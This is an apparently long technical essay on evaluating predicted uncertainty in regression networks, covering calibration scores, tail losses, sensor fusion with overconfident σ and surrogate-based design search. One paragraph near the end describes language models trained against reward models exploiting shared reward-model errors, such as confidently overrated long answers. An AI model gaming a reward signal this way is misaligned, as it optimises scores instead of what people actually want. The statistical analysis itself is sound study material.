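In theory, the expected value of a proper score splits into a calibration part and a sharpness part, and Gruber extends this decomposition beyond classification. But in regression, estimating the calibration part is as hard as checking distribution calibration, and for the same reason.

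### Does σ rank the errors correctly?

Sometimes it is enough to know which predictions to distrust. For this, researchers in computer vision use a sparsification curve. They remove the test case with the largest σ, recompute the mean absolute error (MAE) of the rest, and repeat. If large σ goes with large errors, the curve falls. An oracle curve removes the cases with the largest actual errors first, which is the best possible order. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the area between the two curves, relative to the MAE of the full set:

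AUSE = ∫₀¹ [MAE_σ(α) − MAE_oracle(α)] / MAE(0) dα

Here α is the share of cases removed. Ilg and colleagues described the measure in words in 2018, and *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defined it formally.

In our data the full MAE is 2.4 m. After two removals the oracle reaches 0.87 m. The matched forecaster reaches 1.87 m on average if we break ties at random, because it gives the same σ to all the partly hidden people and only some of them have the 7 m errors. Its AUSE is 0.20. The narrow forecaster has the same AUSE because only the order of the σ values matters, so multiplying or dividing them all by a thousand would change nothing. The constant forecaster gives everyone the same σ, which provides no ranking, and its AUSE is 0.62.

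| Measure | Constant | Narrow | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile calibration error (points) | 6.7 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| ENCE | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mean squared normalised residual (ideal: 1) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1-Wasserstein distance | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| NLL | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.30 |
| CRPS (m) | 1.97 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| AUSE | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the NLL and the CRPS clearly single out the matched forecaster.

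### "ECE" is not one formula

Many regression papers report an "expected calibration error" (ECE). The name comes from classification, where it is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Regression papers use the name for several different formulas.

The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) defines the ECE as a weighted average of the absolute gaps in the calibration plot, and obtains 0.043 for a toy problem. It notes that Kuleshov and colleagues never defined an ECE for regression. Their score is a weighted sum of squared gaps, Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)². Sicking and colleagues credit them with an ECE but compute a different quantity, dividing the range of F(y) into B equal bins and summing the absolute differences between each bin's share of cases and 1/B.

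For the constant forecaster, the average absolute gap is 0.067, the sum of squared gaps is 0.075, and the sum over ten bins is 0.8. For the narrow forecaster, the three values are 0.078, 0.075 and 1.2, so the sum of squared gaps doesn't distinguish them. Two papers that use different formulas may therefore report an "ECE" of 0.07 and 0.8 for the same model.

"Quantile calibration error" is ambiguous as well. The comparison in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a score computed by sorting cases into bins by σ and checking what share of the r² values in each bin is below a threshold.

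### Which measure should we trust?

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared four measures: the sum of squared gaps (which they call calibration error), the NLL, AUSE, and Spearman's rank correlation between σ and the absolute error. They generated four data sets with known distributions and trained two models on 100,000 examples from each: a deep ensemble and an energy-based model, which can predict distributions of any shape. They then computed the measures on test sets of 8 to 65,536 cases. All four measures stabilized at around 1,000 cases. The calibration error was the most stable, followed by AUSE, the NLL and the Spearman correlation.

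One of the data sets has two equally likely target values for each input. The ensemble predicted the midpoint with a wide spread, so the target was almost never near its prediction. Its AUSE was still almost perfect, at 0.007, because the error was always about half the distance between the two values and σ followed that distance. Its calibration error was 0.023, compared with 0.0001 for the true distribution. In another data set the noise was the same everywhere, so there was nothing to rank, and even the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.59.

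Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues also tested a network that estimates depth from two camera images, adding increasing noise to the images. The average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, while the calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17 and AUSE fell from 0.16 to 0.10. They take this as a sign that the network's uncertainty estimates are robust to noise, but it also shows that both scores can improve while the average error grows more than fivefold.

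They conclude that the calibration error is the most stable and interpretable of the four measures, because zero has a clear meaning, though it doesn't capture how wrong predictions can be. They discourage the Spearman correlation, which was close to zero in nearly all their tests. The evidence against the Spearman correlation looks doubtful. In one data set, the standard deviation of the noise varies between 0 and 0.4, so errors are clearly larger where σ is larger. The rank correlation for the true σ should be about 0.5, but they report 0.03, which seems more likely to come from an error in the computation than from a defect in the measure.

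Wibbeke and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 13 measures on 16 real data sets and 10 synthetic ones without noise. They trained a deep ensemble of five small networks on each data set and checked whether the measures ranked the 26 results in the same order. They found two groups of measures. The first contains the NLL, the CRPS, the RMSE, average sharpness and two scores for quantiles and intervals. The second contains the ENCE and three scores based on coverage or quantile levels. On the real data, rankings from different groups sometimes correlated negatively. On a forest fire data set, the ensemble appeared highly reliable under the first group of measures but received the worst rating of all under the second.

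Wibbeke and colleagues see this as a serious inconsistency because they think a good model should score well on every measure. But the first group includes the RMSE, which doesn't depend on σ, so the group's rankings probably reflect how hard each data set is to predict. A model can be accurate but badly calibrated, and we should expect its scores to differ between the groups.

They next applied four post-training correction methods to the 16 real data sets and counted changes of more than 3% in each measure. For nearly every combination of method and data set, at least one measure improved while another got worse, so an author who wants to report success can almost always find a measure that improved.

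Wibbeke and colleagues then simulated perfectly calibrated predictions and deliberately degraded them to find out which measures are right. In the hardest test, they multiplied the means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the σ values by factors from 1.1 to 0.9. Most of the second group wrongly showed an improvement on about half of the data sets. The ENCE, the NLL and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) detected the damage fairly consistently. The CWC is the average interval width with an exponential penalty for low coverage. With the usual setting, 90% coverage from a 95% interval multiplies the CWC by about 13.

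Most proper scores did not detect even a 10% cut in every σ. This result depends heavily on the 3% threshold, which favours measures whose ideal value is zero. For Gaussian errors, such a cut raises the expected CRPS by only 0.3%, because most of the CRPS comes from noise that no forecaster can avoid. The ENCE of a calibrated model, however, starts near zero, so a rise to 11% is a very large relative change.

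Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE for general use. The CWC was slightly more reliable, but it requires choosing a penalty setting and checks only one coverage level. They also advise reporting several measures and using at least 500 to 1,000 test cases, with about 100 per bin, a figure they call an educated guess.

Before training, Wibbeke and colleagues ran an automatic outlier detector on every data set in the benchmark and deleted the cases it flagged, a step described in the appendix. This matters for safety because their recommendation comes from data without the most unusual cases. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) cites Pernot's finding that the ENCE is not resistant to outliers.

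## Why is a large error with a small predicted variance a failure of its own kind?

Suppose a network predicts σ = 1 m for each of 1,000 pedestrians. For 990 of them that value is correct, so their normalised residuals follow a standard normal distribution. The other ten are 20 m nearer to the car than the network predicts, so their normalised residuals are r = −20. Under the predicted Gaussian, an error of that size has a probability below 10⁻⁸⁸.

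The 90% intervals contain the true distance for 891 of the 1,000 pedestrians, or 89.1%. Most evaluators would call that excellent, since chance alone moves the coverage of a perfectly calibrated network by about one percentage point on a test set of this size. The quantile calibration error looks just as good. The ten distances lie below all nine predicted quantiles from 10% to 90%, but this adds an average gap of only 0.5 points. Evaluators wouldn't notice it, because chance gives even a perfectly calibrated network an error of about 1.1 points on 1,000 cases.

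The mean square of the normalised residuals, by contrast, is (990 × 1 + 10 × 400)/1,000 = 4.99 instead of 1, and ten pedestrians account for four fifths of it. Over the worst 1% of cases, the mean of |r| is 20, compared with about 2.9 for a calibrated Gaussian network.

If the network instead predicts σ = 0.1 m for those ten people, with the same 20 m error, their |r| rises to 200 and the mean of r² over all predictions rises to 401. The coverage is still 89.1%, and the quantile calibration error doesn't change either.

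Uniform overconfidence is easier to detect and correct. If σ were half of what it should be for all 1,000 pedestrians, the mean squared normalised residual would be 4, not far from the 4.99 above, but the 90% intervals would contain only 59% of the true distances. A coverage check would reveal the problem, and doubling every σ would fix it. In the original example, doubling every σ would make the intervals too wide for 990 pedestrians and still leave the other ten with |r| = 10.

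If the predicted σ is 20 m, the same 20 m error gives r = −1. The estimate is still bad, but the large σ is a reason for the car not to rely on it.

### How fast each score grows

Coverage is the share of cases that fall inside their predicted intervals, so one case among M can change it by at most 1/M, however large its error. The same limit applies to the share of cases below each predicted quantile, and therefore to the quantile calibration error. Ten cases in 1,000 can't move either score by more than one percentage point.

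The CRPS has no such limit. When |r| is large, the formula for a Gaussian prediction reduces to

CRPS ≈ |y − μ| − σ/√π

so σ hardly affects the penalty. It matters much more in the NLL, which contains r²/2.

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, propose a proper score that lies between these two. Their scaled CRPS, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, is

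E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the predictive distribution. Dividing by E|X − X′|, which is proportional to σ, makes the penalty grow in proportion to |r|.

For a single error of 20 m, the scores are as follows:

| Predicted σ | r | Inside the 90% interval? | CRPS | Scaled CRPS | NLL (no constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | −1 | yes | 12.0 m | 2.6 | 3.5 |
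| 1 m | −20 | no | 19.4 m | 17.8 | 200 |
| 0.1 m | −200 | no | 19.9 m | 176 | 19,998 |

The contrast is sharper in the averages over all 1,000 pedestrians. When σ falls from 1 m to 0.1 m for the ten bad cases, the average CRPS rises from 0.753 to 0.758 m, while the average NLL rises from 2.5 to 200. The 1-Wasserstein distance, which grows in proportion to |r|, rises from 0.2 to 2.0.

The CRPS also penalises underconfidence more than overconfidence, which doesn't suit safety. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. A σ that is ten times too small raises the expected CRPS by 0.18 m, while a σ that is ten times too large raises it by 1.8 m. The expected NLL instead rises by 47 when σ is too small and by 1.8 when it is too large. Someone who thinks overconfidence is the worse fault should therefore not choose between networks by the CRPS alone.

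σ also affects how much each case counts in an average score. Bolin and Wallin compare two cases whose true standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. With the CRPS, the network that does better on the noisier case will probably get the better average score, even if it is much worse on the other case. With the NLL and the scaled CRPS, the same relative mistake carries the same penalty in both cases. They add that an evaluator sometimes wants to weight cases by scale. This arguably applies to pedestrian distances, since an error of 20 m is worse than one of 20 cm, whatever σ was.

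The ENCE is harder to classify. It has no upper limit, because the RMSE of a bin grows without bound as an error in it grows. But it averages the predicted variances in a bin before comparing them with the errors, so a tiny σ can have little effect on the result. If the network predicts σ = 1 m for all 1,000 pedestrians, they form a single bin and the ENCE is 123%. If it lowers σ to 0.1 m for the ten bad cases and the pedestrians are split into ten bins, those cases share the lowest bin with 90 ordinary ones, and the ENCE falls to about 60% even though the network has become more dangerous.

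Calibration scores also conflict on real data. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, shows that comparing the mean squared error with the mean predicted variance can lead to a different conclusion from the mean squared normalised residual. He prefers normalised residuals, but even these need great care when their distribution has heavy tails, and he expects the ENCE to have the same problem.

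### A real network with a good calibration score

Two models can have similar bounded scores but vastly different unbounded ones. For one of their data sets, which contains measurements of 4,176 abalones (a kind of shellfish), Sicking and colleagues trained a single network with a variance output and an ensemble of five such networks. The two were equally accurate, with an RMSE of 0.65 on standardised targets, and their quantile-based calibration errors were close, at 0.252 and 0.238. But the average NLL was about 205 million for the single network and −0.07 for the ensemble.

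A single animal could account for the average NLL of 205 million over 4,176 cases. That would take one case with |r| ≈ 1.3 million, and if its error was about 1 on the standardised scale, its σ would have been a little under a millionth. The published numbers don't show how many cases contributed. They are also not quite consistent, since the Wasserstein distance for the same network is about 31 million, while an NLL of 205 million limits the average |r| to about 20,000. Different lower limits on σ in the two computations might explain this. Either number shows that the network failed badly on at least one case, which its quantile-based score did not reveal.

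### Expected tail loss

To measure such failures directly, Sicking and colleagues proposed the expected tail loss (ETL). They compute |r| for every test case, find the 99% quantile q of these values, and average the cases beyond it:

ETL = mean of |rᵢ| over all cases with |rᵢ| > q

With 1,000 test cases, the ETL is the mean of the ten largest |r|. For a standard normal distribution, q is 2.576 and the ETL is 2.89. In the pedestrian example, the ETL is 20, or 200 with the smaller σ.

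They look only at cases where |r| is large because they think underestimating uncertainty may do more harm than overestimating it, which is likely to make a system behave conservatively. This assumes the system responds to a large σ by slowing down or asking for help. The comparison is less clear if unnecessary caution is itself dangerous, as when a car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason. Still, unlike a narrow interval around a wrong distance, a wide interval at least lets the rest of the system choose caution.

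The target for the ETL is 2.9, and a lower value isn't necessarily better. In the example, a network that output σ = 100 m for everyone would have an ETL of about 0.2, since even the ten bad cases would have |r| = 0.2. An ETL near 2.9 is meaningful only if the bulk of the predictions is also calibrated, so Sicking and colleagues computed the ETL only for the three methods with the best quantile-based scores, none of which came close to 2.9.

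The ETL is still an average, so a single extreme error can have little effect on it. One case with |r| = 20 among 10,000 otherwise perfect cases raises it only from 2.9 to about 3.1. The ETL also ignores the sign of r, although a pedestrian who is 20 m nearer than predicted is in far more danger than one who is 20 m further away. It therefore makes sense to publish the largest |r| in each direction as well.

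### Testing whether uncertainty is realistic

Some of the same researchers had run into heavy tails before, in work that they presented at a workshop in 2019. Sicking, Kister and colleagues (2021), in *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism*, call predicted uncertainty realistic if the actual errors could plausibly have come from the predicted Gaussians. In that case r² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. For a network that outputs d numbers at once, the squared Mahalanobis distance takes the place of r²:

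M² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

Here Σ is the predicted covariance matrix, which contains the d variances and the covariances between the outputs. If the outputs are independent, M² is the sum of the d squared normalised residuals. If the predicted uncertainty is realistic, the values of M² over the test set should follow a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, and a standard statistical test can check this.

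They applied the test to SqueezeDet, a compact network that draws boxes around road users, on KITTI images. Each box has four numbers, two for its centre and two for its size. They estimated Σ with Monte Carlo dropout. The p-value was close to zero, so they rejected the hypothesis that the uncertainty was realistic.

The spread of the dropout samples was about a tenth the size of the actual errors. Even after Sicking and colleagues rescaled the samples to match the variance of the real M² values, the real values had a much heavier tail. For a Gaussian, 99% of errors lie within 2.576σ, but the range that contained 99% of the actual errors was wider, in some cases far wider. The predicted direction of the error was no better than random. Larger σ did go with larger errors on average, so the dropout spread would have been useful for ranking detections, but it couldn't serve as an upper bound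 on the error. Sicking and colleagues therefore recommend describing the remaining risk with quantiles or with averages over the tail. They note that their network was small and had dropout in only one layer, so the result doesn't show that dropout fails in general.

Whether this test would detect the ten pedestrians depends on how it compares the two distributions. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. In the 1,000-case example, that gap is one percentage point before chance fluctuations, and the test typically rejects only when the gap exceeds about 4.3 points. The network would therefore pass, and it would pass by the same margin if |r| were 200.

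This matters because recent work has adopted that version. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) include the realism criterion in a benchmark for networks that locate objects around a car in three dimensions. They found the p-value "highly sensitive" and report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap instead, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their main score is the miscalibration area, the average gap between stated and observed coverage over all interval widths. The two scores behaved similarly across methods, so they conclude that the miscalibration area is a reliable proxy for realism.

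But both scores are bounded, so their agreement gives no information about the tail. The benchmark's best results for object position are a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 6.7 and a miscalibration area of 1.5%. Without chance fluctuations, the network with ten catastrophic errors per thousand would score about 1 and 0.5%, better than every detector in the benchmark.

### Is the error large, or is σ just tiny?

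A very large |r| is not always dangerous. A network that predicts the distance to a parked car with σ = 1 mm and is wrong by 2 cm has |r| = 20, the same as the network that is wrong by 20 m with σ = 1 m, but the 2 cm error would not hurt anyone. If extreme residuals mostly came from such small errors, the ETL would not measure a safety problem.

Sicking and colleagues checked this for the three methods in their ETL comparison and report that large |r| values went with large absolute errors on average, rather than coming from small errors paired with even smaller σ. This is useful evidence that the ETL is relevant in practice. But the result is an average over many networks and data sets, and they give no figures for how strong the association was or how often it failed. Their targets were also standardised, so "large" means large compared with the spread of that data set, and whether such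 an error could injure somebody depends on the task.

The remedy is to report the error alongside r. For each of the worst cases, a reader needs μ, σ and y, or equivalently r and the signed error in metres. For a whole test set, the most informative number is a joint count, such as how many pedestrians were both more than 5 m and more than 5σ nearer than predicted. This count is ten in the 1,000-case example and zero for a network with a thousand errors of 2 cm and σ = 1 mm, even though that network's ETL is 20.

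Another option is to keep the effective σ from falling below the label error. If the measured distances are accurate only to about 10 cm, dividing the error by √(σ² + 0.1²) instead of σ reduces the parked car's |r| from 20 to 0.2, but the pedestrians' |r| only from 20 to 19.9. Evaluators have to base the 10 cm on what they know about the measuring device, not on the residuals, or the adjustment could hide real failures.

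### Who decides which outliers count?

The opposite worry is that unbounded scores give a few cases too much influence. In a test set of 1,000 cases with otherwise perfectly calibrated predictions, a single wrong label that produces r = 30 raises the mean squared normalised residual from 1 to 1.9 and the ETL from 2.9 to about 5.6. One such labelling error could therefore change which of two networks looks safer.

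Statisticians call a score robust if such cases have little effect on it. *MVG-CRPS* (2024), which proposes a training loss for forecasts of several quantities at once, criticises the NLL for its sensitivity to outliers and presents the CRPS as the more robust alternative. Bolin and Wallin classify even the CRPS as not robust and construct a version that is. Robustness is clearly desirable if the outliers are mistakes in the data, but if they are the network's own errors, such as placing a child ten metres too far away, a robust score barely reacts to the cases that matter most.

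*On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024) gives a statistical argument for bounded scores. When residuals are heavy-tailed, a few cases dominate the mean of r², which makes tests based on it unreliable. Interval coverage is less affected. Of 33 data sets from earlier work by Jacobs and colleagues, 18 passed the test of average calibration and 5 failed. The paper calls the other 10 untestable, whether by coverage, the mean of r² or the NLL, because of their heavy tails or outliers.

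This is reasonable as a statement about statistics, but for someone who has to rely on the predictions, very heavy tails in 10 of 33 data sets are themselves a finding. That person should not treat "untestable" as "not shown to be miscalibrated". The paper suggests improving the distributions, for instance by collecting training data where the model is weak, which is better than looking for a score that the model passes.

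A trimmed score, which leaves out the most extreme cases, is misleading on its own. Removing the worst 1% of the 1,000 pedestrians by |r| removes exactly the ten bad cases, and the remaining 990 look perfectly calibrated. Sicking and colleagues mention filtering extreme outliers to stabilise the Wasserstein distance, in the same paper that introduces the ETL to study those outliers. Using both can be sensible if the trimmed score describes only the bulk of the predictions and the ETL covers the untrimmed tail.

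Whether trimming is legitimate depends on the reason for removing a case. If a person checks the image and the measurement and finds that the label belongs to a cyclist, not the pedestrian, the case is not evidence about the network's σ. Correcting the label is better than deleting the case, since the pedestrian was really there. The check should also include a random sample of cases with small |r|, because checking only large values would miss label mistakes that made the network look better. It is also acceptable to exclude cases by a rule fixed before anyone has seen the predictions, such as leaving out all distances recorded while the sensor was reporting a fault.

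A large |r| is not a valid reason to remove a case, and neither is an unusual input. The automatic detector that Wibbeke and colleagues ran before training removed cases for being unusual, even if their labels were right. If nobody can tell whether a label is wrong, the honest course is to publish the scores with and without the doubtful cases and to state how many there are.

Evaluations of object detectors can trim large errors without calling it trimming. To judge a detector's σ, an evaluator first has to decide which predicted box belongs to which real object. In their SqueezeDet experiments, Sicking and colleagues excluded a predicted box if its intersection over union with the true box was at most 0.1. Beemelmanns and colleagues compute their regression scores only for objects whose predicted centre lies within 2 m of the true one. Some such rule is hard to avoid, because a box far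 from every object may not be an estimate of any of them. But under the 2 m rule, a pedestrian whom the network places 20 m too far away counts as one false detection and one missed person. This failure is included in the detection scores but not in the calibration score for σ.

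## How does such an error become a danger in a working system?

In a car, the predicted distance μ and its σ go to other software. A tracking filter combines them with radar readings, and a braking rule uses them to set a safety margin. These components give μ more weight when σ is small, so an error with a small σ has more influence than the same error with a large one.

### Fusion weights each estimate by 1/σ²

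Suppose two sensors estimate the same distance. If their errors are independent and their σ values are right, the most accurate weighted average uses the weights 1/σ²:

fused μ = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

fused σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving object, repeats this calculation whenever a new measurement arrives.

Suppose a child is 12 m from the car. The radar measures 12 m with σ = 1 m, but the network outputs 30 m with σ = 0.1 m. The weights are 1 and 100, so the fused estimate is 29.8 m with σ = 0.1 m, which is far worse than the radar's estimate alone. If the network had output the same wrong distance with σ = 18 m, the fused estimate would have been about 12.1 m.

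Later radar readings correct the estimate slowly. If nothing moves and the network contributes nothing more, it takes 100 radar readings of 12 m to bring the estimate down to 21 m. By then the filter's σ is 0.07 m, but its estimate is still off by 9 m. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) notes that engineers call this the over-confidence problem. Real filters give less weight to old measurements because objects move, so they recover faster, unless the network keeps outputting 30 m.

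Engineers call an estimate consistent if its stated variance is at least as large as its expected squared error. According to *Covariance Intersection-based Invariant Kalman Filtering(DInCIKF) for Distributed Pose Estimation* (2024), a Kalman filter's fused output is guaranteed to be consistent if its inputs are consistent, unbiased and uncorrelated. But a network's estimates can be consistent on average over all pedestrians and still be inconsistent where σ is smallest, which is where the filter gives them the most weight.

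For example, the forecaster from the section on measurement predicts variances that are right on average but swapped between the two groups, with σ = 5 m for people in full view and 1 m for partly hidden people. Fusing its predictions with a radar that has σ = 2 m gives an RMSE of 3.1 m, which is worse than the radar's 2 m alone. With the right σ for each group, the fused RMSE would be 1.5 m.

Correlated errors can make the filter overconfident even if σ is right for every image. A network that misjudges a child's distance in one video frame will probably make nearly the same error in the next. If it outputs σ = 0.5 m in each of 20 frames and the filter treats the errors as independent, the filter's σ falls to 0.11 m while the shared error stays the same.

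*TLIO* (2020) describes a system with this problem. Its network uses a headset's motion sensors to estimate how far the wearer has moved, and passes the displacement and its σ to a Kalman filter. The developers multiply the network's variances by 10 to compensate for correlation over time. *GNIO* (2026), a similar system, also passes its network's σ to its filter.

Covariance intersection is a more conservative way to fuse estimates with unknown correlations, but it also relies on consistent inputs. For a single distance, its usual form keeps the estimate with the smaller σ, which in our example is the wrong one.

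### When a gate rejects the correct measurement

Filter designers know that some measurements are badly wrong, so many filters test each one before using it. Carpenter and D’Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, describe the usual test, which engineers call a consistency gate. For a single distance, the filter computes

m² = (y − μ)² / (P + R)

where y is the new measurement with variance R, and μ is the current estimate with variance P. If both variances are right and the errors are Gaussian, m² exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time, so a 99% gate rejects anything above that. *TLIO* uses the same gate for displacements in three dimensions, where the threshold is 11.345.

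The outcome depends on which estimate the filter already holds:

| Current estimate | New measurement | m² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m, σ = 0.5 m | network: 30 m, σ = 0.1 m | 1,246 | rejected, correctly |
| 12 m, σ = 0.5 m | network: 30 m, σ = 18 m | 1.0 | accepted, moves the estimate by about 1 cm |
| 30 m, σ = 0.1 m | radar: 12 m, σ = 1 m | 321 | rejected, wrongly |
| 30 m, σ = 18 m | radar: 12 m, σ = 1 m | 1.0 | accepted, moves the estimate to 12.1 m |

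If the radar has already established the distance, the gate rejects the network's wrong estimate, and the small σ makes that rejection more likely. But if the network detects the child first, the gate rejects the correct radar reading, and probably the ones after it as well. The radar reading would have passed only if the network's σ had been about 6.9 m or more. Without a gate, the estimate would at least recover slowly.

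Smaller errors can pass the gate even when the current estimate is good. If the filter estimates 12 m with σ = 0.5 m and the network outputs 13.3 m with σ = 0.1 m, m² is 6.5. The filter accepts the measurement and moves its estimate 96% of the way to it. A slowly growing error could therefore pull the estimate far from the truth without the gate rejecting any measurements.

The NASA handbook says that a filter can start rejecting measurements because its covariance has become "overly optimistic". It recommends letting operators reset the covariance while keeping the estimate, or force the filter to accept a chosen type of measurement. It also recommends keeping a backup estimate that new measurements don't change. These measures suit a spacecraft with a ground team, but a car at 50 km/h covers 12 m in 0.9 seconds, so its remedy has to be automatic.

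A system can treat the disagreement as evidence against the stated σ values instead of discarding the newer measurement. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) turns this into a test for two systems that estimate the same vehicle's position. The test divides the squared disagreement by the sum of the stated variances and takes the median over a whole journey. If the result is too large, at least one of the systems understates its errors, provided that the errors aren't negatively correlated. The test doesn't identify which system is at fault, but the car can slow down without that information. Agreement between the systems proves nothing, because errors they share cancel out.

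### Safety margins and hand-over

Suppose a car needs 25 m to stop and brakes whenever μ − 3σ is below 25 m. It also alerts the driver whenever σ exceeds 2 m. A child stands 20 m away, but the network predicts μ = 30 m. If σ is 5 m, the lower limit is 15 m, so the car brakes and alerts the driver. If σ is 0.5 m, the lower limit is 28.5 m and the car does neither. The safety margin and the alert both depend on σ, so a single σ that is far too small disables both when the predicted distance is also wrong.

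A larger multiple of σ doesn't solve this. The rule would have to subtract more than 10σ to catch the error with σ = 0.5 m, and more than 50σ if the network had output 0.1 m. The heavy-tailed errors that Sicking and colleagues found with SqueezeDet also suggest that a larger multiple isn't enough. A fixed minimum margin is less elegant but more dependable here, because a car that always subtracted at least 6 m would brake for this child whatever σ was.

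Handing the most uncertain cases to a person has the same weakness. In the previous section's example of 1,000 pedestrians, σ is 0.1 m for the ten catastrophic errors and 1 m for everyone else. If the system hands over the 200 cases with the largest σ, none of the ten errors is among them. They then make up 1.25% of the unchecked cases, up from 1% before the handover.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw*, warn that overconfident outputs in autonomous robots can lead to unsafe behaviour or missed interventions. A separate monitor might help, and they trained one for camera-controlled vehicles. It predicts the probability that the vehicle will stay safe over the next frames, for example that a racing car will stay on the track. A monitor protects against a network's overconfident errors only if it doesn't fail on the same inputs. This one can also become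 overconfident when the images differ from its training data, so they adapt it during operation.

### Choosing the option with the best prediction

So far the network has made predictions about whatever the camera happened to see, but in design problems an optimiser chooses the inputs. An engineer who wants a wing with little drag or a protein that fluoresces brightly can train a network, called a surrogate, on existing designs and then search for a new design with a better predicted value. Researchers call this offline model-based optimisation when the search can't use new measurements.

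Selecting the highest prediction can produce a large, overconfident error even when the network passes ordinary calibration tests. Suppose 1,000 candidate designs all have a true value of 0. The network's predictions have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, and it outputs σ = 1 for every design, so it is exactly quantile calibrated and variance calibrated. But the highest prediction is about 3.2 on average, which is entirely error, and its 95% interval almost never contains the true value.

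Distribution calibration would prevent this bias if the candidates were independent draws from the population on which the network is calibrated. Designs with a prediction of 3.2 would then have an average true value of 3.2, even when they were picked for having the highest prediction. A search usually breaks that condition by moving away from the training data. *Diversity By Design* (2025) notes that surrogates may overestimate such unfamiliar designs and that optimisers often exploit this.

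The obvious remedy is to penalise uncertainty by maximising μ − kσ instead of μ. With k = 2, three designs might score as follows:

| Design | μ | σ | μ − 2σ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 14 | 0.2 | 13.6 | 6 |

The penalty stops the search from choosing B, but the search then chooses C instead of A. A penalised search favours designs with a high μ and a small σ, so if the network makes overconfident errors in the favourable direction, a long search is likely to find them. If one design in 10,000 is like C, a random test set of 1,000 designs has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a search through 100,000 designs encounters ten on average.

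Reward models have the same problem. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a language model's answer, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Developers can train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the predicted ratings differ. This should help when only some of the reward models are wrong, but not when they all make the same error. If length and quality were correlated in the training data, all of the reward models may confidently overrate long answers. The same argument applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded data to choose actions with a high predicted value.

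The benefit of better uncertainty estimates depends on the task. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) replaced an ensemble with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose σ typically grows with distance from the training data. For green fluorescent protein, the mean score of the proposed sequences rose from 0.48 to 0.67, while the best score barely changed (0.96 and 0.97). Scores fell slightly on some other tasks. The improvement may not come from σ alone, because the Gaussian process also replaced the ensemble's μ. The proposed proteins were also less novel, so the search may simply have stayed closer to known sequences.

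The most encouraging result comes from a search that did not rely on σ alone. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) trained an ensemble of five networks on a database of 150,000 simulations. They used held-out simulations to set the width of joint 95% intervals. These intervals contained all 14 relevant outputs at once in 94.71% of ordinary test cases. On deliberately different designs, a variant that accounted for distance from the training data did so in 91.08% of cases.

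Their optimiser then searched 16,384 wings, and they excluded any that were too far from the training data. They selected 20 wings, then simulated each at three speeds. The joint intervals contained the simulated values in 58 of the 60 cases, and the average error was almost the same as on the random test set. So selection does not always destroy calibration. But the check used the same simulator as the training data, and searching over wings with six shape parameters is much easier than searching over proteins or paragraphs of text. The sample is also too small to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

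Defining "too far from the data" is harder for more complex designs. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) argues that existing methods identify unfamiliar designs in an ad hoc way that may miss part of the unfamiliar region. Another approach changes μ instead of σ. One method in the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) trains the surrogate to predict mediocre values for designs far from the data, so that a search is less likely to select them.

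### Evidence from working systems

Rønning and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that stated uncertainties in navigation can be badly wrong, although they tested classical filters, not neural networks. They ran four filters that track a vehicle or a walking person with a laser scanner on 67 recorded journeys. On the 12 easier journeys, three of the filters had typical errors below 0.3 m, so their accuracy gave no reason to suspect a problem. But the stated variances would have had to be from 570 times to 6.7 million times larger to match the errors, and the regions that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did.

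Each filter had an average error of 5 m or more on at least 21 of the 55 harder journeys. In the worst case, which occurred in an urban tunnel, the stated uncertainty was a few centimetres while the error was on the order of a kilometre. A vehicle that relied on such a filter could not detect that its position estimate was wrong.

Rønning and colleagues traced the overconfidence to how the filters count evidence. One filter treats about 5,700 laser points per scan as independent measurements, which implies a σ of about 0.7 mm, while its actual error on the same journey was about 6 cm. Errors in calibration or in the map shift all the points together, so on that journey a whole scan gave only as much information as one or two independent points. The filter's stated uncertainty depended on its settings and hardly at all on how well the scans fitted the map.

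*TLIO* reports that its system, which uses a neural network and a filter, failed when people moved in ways that were missing from the training data, such as side-stepping for three minutes or rolling on a chair. One of the harder cases came from very wrong network outputs, but another came from poor starting values in the filter.

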